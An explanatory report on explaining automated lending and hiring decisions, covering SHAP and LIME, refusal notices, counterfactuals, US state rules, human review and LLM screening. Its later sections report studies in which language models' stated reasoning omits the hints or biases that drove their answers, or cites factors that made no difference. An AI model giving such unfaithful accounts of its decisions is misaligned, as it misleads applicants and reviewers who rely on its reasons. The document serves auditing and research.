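The theorem covers any method whose attributions add up to the gap between the score and the baseline, and which treats each input separately when the model just adds up separate effects. In the worst case, using these attributions to test whether a model is sensitive to an input is no better than tossing a coin, because the rates of correctly flagging sensitive models and correctly clearing insensitive ones add up to at most 1. The result applies to fairly flexible models, such as neural networks, but not to linear models, and it requires a baseline that extends beyond the applicant's immediate neighbourhood.

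Worst cases might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approvals, and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted about as well as random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, though not reliably.

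As a remedy, they suggest changing the input and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten inputs and detect over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms, provided the model's output doesn't change too abruptly. That many runs is practical for a lender using boosted trees. The lender should therefore never use attributions to advise applicants on what to change, and should test any such advice on the model.

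The theorem is less of a problem when SHAP is used to identify the principal reasons for a refusal. A refusal notice has to explain why the applicant scored worse than those who were approved, which is close to what SHAP calculates when approved applicants are the baseline. This comparison does not show whether a small change would help the applicant.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to SHAP even as a measure of which inputs mattered to a decision. One of their examples, adapted here to lending, has three yes-or-no inputs. The lender approves applicants with a credit history if their payment record is clean, and applicants without a history if they have a guarantor. Someone with a history, missed payments and a guarantor is refused, and the guarantor has no bearing on the refusal. Yet the guarantor's Shapley value is 1/8 when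 all combinations of inputs are equally likely.

In a check of all 65,536 possible rules with four yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant input received some credit in at least one case for 99.67% of the rules, and ranked above a relevant one in at least one case for about 62%. These figures count a rule even if only one of its 16 cases goes wrong. Across all the cases, an irrelevant input ranked above a relevant one at most 10% of the time. In a separate test on 3,200 cases from six small datasets, the SHAP software ranked the inputs in the same order as an exact calculation in only 3.53% of cases.

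A lender can't put a factor on a refusal notice just because it matters to other people. The guarantor's SHAP value of 1/8 can be defended as correct for its baseline, because half of the people in that baseline have no credit history and a guarantor does help them. The lender could instead use a baseline of people with credit histories, which would give the guarantor a value of zero.

In later work, the critics extend the misleading examples to models that predict continuous numbers, such as a probability of default (*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, 2026). But in *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé also argue against abandoning Shapley values and propose a new definition that avoids the known flaws. They now object to how SHAP defines the contribution of a set of inputs, and no longer to Shapley's formula.

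### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations don't give applicants sufficient grounds to contest a decision. Suppose LIME shows that, for people similar to a refused applicant, a higher income makes approval less likely. Even if the applicant is right that this is absurd, it proves only that the model's estimates are wrong for someone similar. The estimate for the applicant could still be accurate. Most models make some errors, so finding one in a similar case isn't enough to overturn a particular refusal.

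They identify three kinds of evidence that are strong enough. An applicant can show that an input was wrong and that the correct value would have changed the decision, present information that the model didn't use, or show that equally good models would produce different decisions in their case. If the lender trains 100 versions of its trees in equally defensible ways and 30 of them would approve the applicant, there is at least a 30% chance that the refusal doesn't match the risk the applicant's data support. This bound assumes that the lender has no good reason to prefer the version it uses.

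The argument seems right, but attributions can still help people find such evidence. An applicant who learns that utilisation was the main reason knows to check the reported card balances first.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This is fair for LIME, which fits a second model, but less fair for exact SHAP on trees. Exact SHAP values are calculated directly from the lender's own model, although they greatly compress its behaviour. Explanations can also be made to mislead, so outsiders have good reason to want evidence that an explanation matches the model.

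### Tests before launch

Many of these problems show up in testing, so the lender's validators should test the explanation software before launch and again whenever the model or the baseline changes.

To test fidelity, they can take several hundred past refusals and replace the inputs named as reasons with values from the baseline group. With approved applicants as the baseline, replacing this applicant's utilisation lowers the average score from 16% to 6%, while replacing the debt ratio lowers it only to 9%, which supports listing utilisation first. If replacing an unlisted input lowers the score more than replacing a listed one, the notice may be missing a principal reason. The lender might require the listed inputs to have the larger effect in 95% of the sampled refusals, and examine the rest by hand. Related inputs should be replaced together, for the reason Sudjianto and Burakov give.

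Checking that the attributions add up to the right total isn't enough, because 4 and 7 would still add up to 11 if the software had swapped them. For LIME, the validators should generate new variations on the record and measure how closely the simple model's predictions match the opaque model's scores on them.

Explaining the same refusal 20 times is an easy way to test whether the explanation is stable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists three sources of variation: the sets of inputs that the software samples, the baseline records it draws, and the training of the model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME has its own sources of uncertainty.

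With all applicants as the baseline, the debt ratio led utilisation by only 1 point. Suppose this lead varies between baseline records with a standard deviation of 8 points. With a random sample of 100 records, its standard error is 8 / √100 = 0.8 points, and about one run in ten would put utilisation first. With 2,500 records, the standard error is 0.16 points and the order would almost never change. Fixing the random seed would also make every run identical, but it would hide the order's dependence on the sample. The validators should vary the seed during testing, and the lender should fix it only once the reasons no longer change from one seed to another.

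The lender can also test the software on a model whose reasons it already knows. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to classify a product review, and LIME identified over 90% of those words on average. The lender's old scorecard is the obvious model to start with. If past borrowers are the baseline, SHAP should reproduce the scorecard's shortfalls exactly.

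Linear models are the easy case, so validators should also plant a harder rule, such as the guarantor rule above. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated data in which the age of a credit file raised the risk of default for some people and lowered it for others, depending on their utilisation. Traditional weights of evidence often missed this effect, but estimates from an accurate boosted-tree model recovered it. Weak effects were harder to distinguish from estimation error. Software that can't recover known reasons shouldn't produce refusal notices, though passing such a test doesn't guarantee good explanations of the real model.

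Krishna and colleagues provide measures for comparing methods. Feature agreement is the share of the top reasons that two methods have in common, and rank agreement is the share that they also put in the same position. Suppose one method lists utilisation, debt ratio, missed payments and income, and another lists utilisation, missed payments, debt ratio and length of credit history. Three of the four reasons match, so feature agreement is 0.75, but only utilisation is in the same position, so rank agreement is 0.25. The comparison is useful only if both methods use the same baseline and measure the same thing. If agreement is low, the validators should look at the fidelity results for those refusals, and the lender shouldn't resolve the disagreement by averaging the two lists.

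If the explanations fail, the lender can group more inputs, enlarge the baseline sample or retrain the trees with fewer overlapping inputs. If the explanations still fail, the lender can't show that its notices are accurate and should go back to the scorecard, even if it loses the $62,000 a year it expected to gain from the trees.

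## Giving reasons to applicants and support to human reviewers

Attributions are a list of numbers. Even if they pass every test, the lender has to turn them into a notice the applicant can use and into information that helps an employee decide whether the refusal was right.

### From numbers to principal reasons

Suppose the lender retrains its boosted trees on nine inputs and uses people who narrowly passed as the baseline. Their average risk is 9%, so the attributions for the applicant at 16% add up to 7 points:

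| Input | Attribution (points) | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | +1.8 | Debt |
| Utilisation on all cards | +1.6 | Card use |
| Utilisation on the largest card | +1.3 | Card use |
| Credit applications in the past six months | +1.2 | Recent applications |
| Total card balance | +1.1 | Card use |
| Monthly loan payments | +0.6 | Debt |
| Length of credit history | +0.5 | Length of history |
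| Monthly income | −0.4 | Income |
| Missed payments | −0.7 | Missed payments |

If the lender lists the top four inputs, card utilisation will appear twice in the notice and the applicant's biggest problem will come second. Grouping related inputs fixes this. Card use then adds 4.0 points, debt 2.4, recent applications 1.2 and length of history 0.5. The lender can also run SHAP with each group as a single input. This takes less computation, because six groups form 64 sets, compared with 512 for nine inputs, but the totals may differ slightly if the inputs interact.

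Income and missed payments lowered this applicant's risk, so they can't be reasons for the refusal. The other four groups raised it by 8.1 points in total. To decide which of them to state, the lender could list each group that accounts for at least a tenth of that total, up to a maximum of four, because the CFPB doubts that a longer list helps. The notice would then give card use (49%), debt (30%) and recent applications (15%) as reasons, but not length of history (6%).

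The one-tenth threshold is a judgement, and the lender should set it before launch so that nobody can drop an embarrassing reason later. The lender should also include borderline reasons, because leaving out a principal reason breaks Regulation B, while an extra reason only makes the notice a little longer.

The scorecard gave this applicant only two reasons, card utilisation and the debt-to-income ratio, and both belong on the notice.

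### Writing the notice

The lender can write a sentence for each group in advance, but a sentence that is true of most applicants may be false for a few. "Your credit history is too short" would be wrong for someone whose 30-year history raised their risk in combination with another input. Before printing a sentence, the software should compare the applicant's value with the baseline and send the case to an employee if the difference contradicts the sentence. Monotonic constraints make these contradictions rarer.

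Under the August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, if a principal reason is an inference about someone, such as their socioeconomic status, the notice has to identify the inference and the data behind it. If the company refused someone because their information was incomplete, the notice has to list what was missing.

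The draft is less demanding about specificity. It accepts "health condition information" as a specific enough reason, although this doesn't tell people which condition counted against them. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules, Kerry Thornhill argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong. To meet that standard, a lender would usually have to state the applicant's own figures.

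A poor notice to the refused applicant might read:

> Your application did not meet our internal credit standards. Factors may include your credit profile, REVUTIL_3 and income.

The first sentence gives no reason. "Credit profile" could mean almost anything, and "REVUTIL_3" is the name of a column in the lender's database. Income is simply false, because it added 5 points to this applicant's score. A better notice would be:

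> We refused your loan application for these main reasons:
>
> 1. Your credit card balances are too high compared with your card limits. Your credit report of 2 March lists balances of $9,200, which is 92% of your $10,000 limits.
> 2. Your monthly debt payments are too high compared with your income. We calculated payments of $2,925, which is 45% of your $6,500 income.
>
> If any of these figures is wrong, you can send us the correct one and we will score your application again. An automated system made this decision. You can ask us for details of the system and the data it used, or for an employee to review the decision.

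Regulation B doesn't require the figures, but with them an applicant can notice a card balance they have already paid off. The final lines are there to meet Colorado's requirements. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a lender doesn't have to send a second notice if its federal one also meets those requirements.

Lenders will also need reasons for decisions about existing borrowers. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules Colorado adopted in November expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. The August draft of the rules gives the example of a bank that sends a card debt to collections because a system infers that the customer is unlikely to repay.

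### Finding out what would have changed the decision

Unlike the better notice, a counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have led to an approval. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better result, without requiring the company to reveal how its model works.

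Their method searches for a record x′ that is close to the applicant's record x but gets the target score y. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises records whose score f(x′) misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the applicant. Raising λ forces the score closer to the target. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. If card utilisation typically varies by 20 percentage points, a cut from 92% to 80% counts as 12/20, or 0.6. Without this scaling, a $100 change in income would count for far more than a 12-point change in utilisation.

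For a neural network, software can follow the slope of the score towards the target. Decision trees have no slope to follow, so the software tries values on either side of each threshold.

The lender's scorecard has four inputs with three bins each, which makes 81 combinations, few enough to check them all. Nine of these keep the applicant's income and missed payments as they are. Six of the nine pass, all with utilisation at or below 80%, so the smallest change that would let the applicant pass is to cut utilisation from 92% to 80%.

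A search like this can return a record that the applicant could never have. To prevent this, the lender has to hold inputs such as age and past bankruptcies constant, and let others move in only one direction, such as the length of a credit history, which can only increase. Linked inputs also have to change together. For example, if the applicant's card limits total $10,000, cutting utilisation to 80% also means paying off $1,200 of card debt.

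In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan point out that a change in an input doesn't always match something a person can do. The applicant might borrow the $1,200 elsewhere to pay down the cards. They would then pass on this scorecard, because their debt-to-income ratio is already in the worst bin and can't lower their score any further. But they would owe as much as before. The lender should look for loopholes like this before it gives applicants advice.

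The applicant may also need months to pay off $1,200, and the lender might change its scorecard in the meantime. If it starts the worst utilisation bin at 75% instead of 80%, the applicant will come back at 80% and be refused again. Advising 70% instead of 80% would add a safety margin, but the applicant would have to pay off another $1,000. The lender could instead honour its advice for six months, provided nothing else in the application has got worse. Before launching a new version, it should rerun the counterfactuals it has recently given and count how many no longer lead to approval.

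### When reasons and counterfactuals differ

Principal reasons compare the applicant with other people, while a counterfactual compares them with the same applicant with slightly different inputs, so the two can identify different inputs. For example, the debt-to-income ratio is the refused applicant's second principal reason, but no change to that ratio alone would have got them the loan.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose another applicant has 50% utilisation, a debt-to-income ratio of 30%, a monthly income of $4,000 and one missed payment. Their score is 545 + 0 + 0 − 20 + 0 = 525. The missed payment puts them 25 points below average, and their next largest shortfall is 3 points, so the missed payment is clearly the main reason for the refusal.

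The applicant can't undo a missed payment. If they changed only the other three inputs, they would need the best bin on all three to reach 551 points and just pass. One of those bins is an income above $6,000, even though income played no part in the reasons because the applicant's points for it are exactly average. Waiting is more realistic, since the applicant will have 558 points once the missed payment is more than two years old, if nothing else changes.

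A lender that presented these changes as its reasons would wrongly tell this applicant that their income was too low. The lender should therefore put reasons and advice under separate headings. If the search finds no realistic change, the lender should give only the reasons.

### When human involvement counts

The employee who reviews a refusal needs reasons too. Whether California's and Colorado's new rules apply depends partly on what that employee does.

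California's rules don't apply if a person is genuinely involved in the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, this means the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Colorado instead presumes that the output influenced the decision unless the company shows otherwise. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the rule in August, each with a different way to rebut the presumption. Under the first, a company could show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. Under the second, it could show that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome. The October draft used the second version, a choice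 that Crenshaw supported despite objecting to the presumption itself.

Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted Rule 6.2, which applies the presumption to a rank, score, classification or recommendation that the company reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". In Staney's reading, the presumption applies to an employer as soon as a recruiter sees the score.

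Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list. Under the rules, a company can offer evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the AI output also counts in the company's favour.

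With a careful hiring manager, a tool could therefore fall outside both states' rules, but in Colorado the employer would need to have kept the evidence. An employer in both states might as well collect Colorado's evidence everywhere. Staney reports that the adopted rules weren't yet final in early December, and a court order in xAI's lawsuit has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision.

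Colorado also gives people a right to human review after an adverse outcome, to the extent commercially reasonable. Under the statute, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the available primary evidence without defaulting to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the principal factors behind it. According to Seyfarth, the proposed rules would make this review "a staffed, documented process". The adopted rules give companies 10 days to confirm a request and 45 to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" in it.

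That ban is in tension with the reviewer's need to know the principal factors, because a lender with an opaque model has to use software to calculate them. The safest approach is probably to calculate and store the factors when the system makes the original decision, then give the reviewer the stored list with the application.

### Evidence that a review was genuine

No single measure can prove that a reviewer thought about a case, so a company needs several:

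| Evidence | A good sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviewers spend longer on difficult cases | A file can be open while nobody reads it |
| Other material read | Reviewers cite documents that the model didn't use | Citing a document doesn't prove that it mattered |
| A view recorded before seeing the score | It sometimes differs from the score | Reviewers may write something too vague to compare |
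| Authority to disagree | Overrides take effect without a manager's approval | Targets or extra paperwork may still discourage them |
| Override rate | Reviewers overturn decisions known to be wrong | A low rate may mean an accurate model or an inattentive reviewer |

Time is the easiest form of support to check in advance. Spending 15 minutes on each of the lender's 4,600 refusals would take 1,150 hours a year, which is most of a full-time job. If the lender budgets only 77 hours, each refusal gets about one minute, which isn't enough to read an application and a credit report.

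The override rate is harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers examine 400 borderline refusals a year and overturn two. The model may almost always be right, or the reviewers may be clicking "agree" without reading. In the EU, such a low rate might also suggest that the decision "draws strongly" on the score, the condition the Court of Justice set in the SCHUFA case.

The lender can tell which explanation is right by taking 40 test applications with known errors, such as a card debt that belongs to someone else, and mixing them in with the real ones. If reviewers catch 36 of the errors, they are reading the files and the low override rate on real cases is reassuring, but if they catch only four, they are not providing much of a check.

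Frequent overrides don't prove good judgement either. If reviewers use overrides to approve 100 applicants with an average predicted risk of 13%, and the scores are calibrated, about 13 should default. If only six do, the reviewers probably noticed something the model missed, since six is about two standard errors below 13 (the standard error is about 3.4 defaults). If 13 do, the reviewers added no information and approved loans that lose money on average.

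### Whether explanations help reviewers

Experiments give only weak support to the idea that reviewers make better decisions when they know the reasons for a score. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked missed more of its large mistakes than those who could not, and they were no more likely to follow it when that would have helped them.

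Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. People working with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly change the combined performance. Working together tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was more accurate than the people, and to improve it when the people were more accurate.

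This average may understate what a lender's reviewers can contribute. Most participants in such experiments see the same information as the AI, while a loan officer can phone an employer or read a letter about a medical bill. But a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and score can add little, however good the explanation.

Explanations may be most valuable when the model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A model built to be systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with explanations that could have revealed the bias,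 but this 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant.

More recent work finds that explanations can increase overreliance, which means following an AI system when it is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with help from a language model. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

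This suggests giving reviewers evidence they can check, such as the credit report behind a card balance, instead of a more persuasive account of the score. Asking them to commit to a view before they see the score may also help. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021), an experiment with 199 people, found that making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance compared with just showing them explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a lender should expect some reviewers to complain.

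### Whether a person is enough of a safeguard

Research on hiring suggests that human reviewers may not correct for a faulty or biased model, although companies often point to them as their main protection against one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even some people who considered them poor or unimportant.

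Training doesn't necessarily prevent reviewers from being misled by flawed AI advice. In a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues put deliberate errors in some of a language model's advice. Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnosis, compared with 84.9% for those who received advice without the errors.

The effort needed to disagree with an AI also affects how often reviewers do so. For *Bias in the Loop*, also from 2025, Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues ran an image-labelling experiment with 2,784 people. Participants who had to correct the AI's errors accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. A lender should expect few overrides if each one requires a two-page justification while an approval takes one click.

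The best evidence for human review comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. A technical fault once caused the system to display wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they could also consult the details of the call and other records. Experienced reviewers with independent information can therefore catch some errors, which fits Colorado's emphasis on what the decision-maker read besides the system's output.

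Human review alone isn't enough, because reviewers will still miss some errors. If 2% of the lender's 4,600 refusals rest on wrong data and reviewers catch half of these, 46 people a year are still wrongly refused. Reviewers who see only refusals will never notice a mistaken approval. And reviewers who look at one application at a time can't tell that the model overstates risk for everyone in group B, because each score may look reasonable on its own. The lender can find this kind of error only by comparing predictions with outcomes across thousands of decisions.

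## When a language model scores people or recommends a decision

Every model in the lender's example so far has taken a short row of numbers, such as income and card utilisation. CVs and applicants' letters are free text, and companies increasingly give them to large language models (LLMs), which can return a score, a recommendation and a paragraph of reasons.

Using a language model weakens several checks that work on a scorecard. A CV has no fixed list of inputs, so nobody can say in advance what might affect its score. The same CV can get a different answer on a second run, or after the supplier changes the model. The reasons the model gives can sound plausible without describing what drove the score. US bank supervisors offer little guidance on these problems, because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

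### Why the same file can get two answers

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model calculates a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts these scores into probabilities and often draws the next token at random. With raw scores z and a setting called temperature, T, the probability of token i is

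exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the next token will be either "shortlist", with a raw score of 2.0, or "reject", with 1.6. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 60% and 40%, so the model rejects the same candidate in about four runs out of ten. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the model's stated reasons change with the decision.

A language model can give different results for the same input even at a temperature of 0, when the software always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of additions, so a candidate's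 result can depend on how busy the server is. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these tiny differences can change which token is picked when the top two scores are close.

Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different texts, according to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of its work. All 1,000 texts were identical when the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Fixing the order slows the model, by about 34% on average in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A company that runs its own model can accept the slowdown in exchange for consistent output, but one that buys access to a supplier's model usually can't. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time.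 OpenAI lets them set a seed for the random draws and provides a "fingerprint" to help them track changes to the system.

Even with the same seed, a model's output can change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the supplier may update the model, or the system may look something up in a database that has changed since the last run. To repeat a decision, the company has to save and reuse the whole text that the model received, including any documents the system retrieved.

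Results for borderline candidates probably vary most between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. An employer could run 200 past CVs through the model 20 times each, see which results change, and have a person decide similar cases.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

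Many LLMs write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness by adding misleading cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

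In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, the researchers planted six types of hints in multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so detail isn't evidence that a justification is honest.

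Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model, so some newer models do much better. A keyword search found the acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' intermediate reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an employer that sees only the final answer would miss most acknowledgements. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact rates depend on the method used.

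Models can also make the opposite error and cite a factor that did not affect the decision. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) varied the details of a scenario in which a model had to decide whether to halt a deployment. When a probability in the scenario was raised, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92–97% of its explanations but changed its decision only 30% of the time. A refusal letter from an LLM could likewise cite an applicant's card balances even though they made no difference.

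Answering exam questions with planted hints is very different from assessing CVs. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, although it was less common in models trained to reason.

Asking the model afterwards why it rejected someone probably won't help much. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Neither model was better at predicting its own behaviour than the other model was at predicting it after training on the same data. Earlier studies had mixed results, but this one found no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons.

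### Changing one detail

A more reliable test is to change one detail in the file and run the model again. Suppose an employer submits each of 1,000 CVs under two names, changing nothing else. The model gives both versions the same result for 910 CVs. Another 60 pass only under the first name and 30 only under the second, so the pass rate is 3 percentage points higher under the first name.

Some of those 90 changes may be ordinary variation between runs. But if the name made no difference, about 45 should go each way. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

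(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so the name almost certainly mattered. The employer can then read the reasons for the 90 changed decisions and count how many mention the name.

Testing a single applicant's file takes repeated runs of both the original and the edited version. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version 30 times. In one example, a model misdescribed a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two parameters whose names had caused the error. A full investigation of one behaviour took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1–2.

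*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for details that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasoning. One LLM suggests details that might influence a decision and writes versions of each file with and without them. The software then checks whether each detail changes decisions and how often the stated reasoning mentions it. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions.

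In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority ones. Where the decision changed, its reasoning mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time. For one applicant, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Five models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, a preference that a lender might never have thought to check for.

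Some of the smaller effects may be noise, because a third of the reported biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. An edit can also change more than the researchers intended, and they discarded 42% of the suggested details for this reason. The method misses any detail that neither the LLM nor a person suggests testing. Not every influence is discrimination, since good English may be a fair requirement for one job and irrelevant to another.

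### Editing bias out of a model

An employer that finds a bias will probably start by telling the model to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt contained realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

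The stated reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed depending on the candidate's apparent group. Removing names might not have solved the problem, because some models also favoured candidates with links to historically Black colleges.

Karvonen and Marks instead edited the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and took the difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, as a direction for race. They did the same for gender. At every layer of the model, they then replaced each activation v with

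v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. If those positions are 4 and 2, then b is 3. The edit moves every CV to 3 along that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

In four open-weight models, this method cut the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also reduced the bias linked to colleges, even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer can't apply it to a closed model it reaches only through a supplier. The study covered only Black and White candidates, and only men and women.

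This is a good example of interpretability research being useful in practice. The edit worked where instructions had failed, and an employer can check the result by swapping names on CVs, without trusting any theory of how the model works. But the researchers already knew which characteristics they wanted to neutralise.

Finding out why a model made a particular decision is harder. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features. They asked another LLM to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually included both the relevant detail and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For one tool, the output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped find behaviours that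 researchers had trained into models, so they may still be useful to investigators, but a lender shouldn't put their output on a refusal notice.

### Can AI judge you?

The form of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested six ways of asking an LLM to screen candidates. They created 210 artificial CVs for 14 jobs in India, including backend engineer and orthopaedic surgeon. Each job had a baseline CV that met its requirements, seven versions with one to three required qualifications removed, and seven with one to three preferred qualifications added. Four open-weight models judged each CV 20 times at a temperature of 0.

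The models gave a yes-or-no decision, a grade from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. A competent screener should usually rate a CV lower once it has lost three required qualifications. The table gives the share of the 14 jobs in which each model did so, on average over its runs:

| Model | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
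| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

For the backend engineer job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the CV met three fewer requirements, but when asked for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted the candidate every time. Scores therefore contain information that yes-or-no answers leave out, but they aren't comparable between models. The cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so an employer that switches models without resetting its cut-off will change who gets an interview.

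Roy and colleagues also had the models mark individual qualifications as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably detected added qualifications but were less reliable at detecting removed ones. DeepSeek detected 87% of the removals and MiniMax only 26%.

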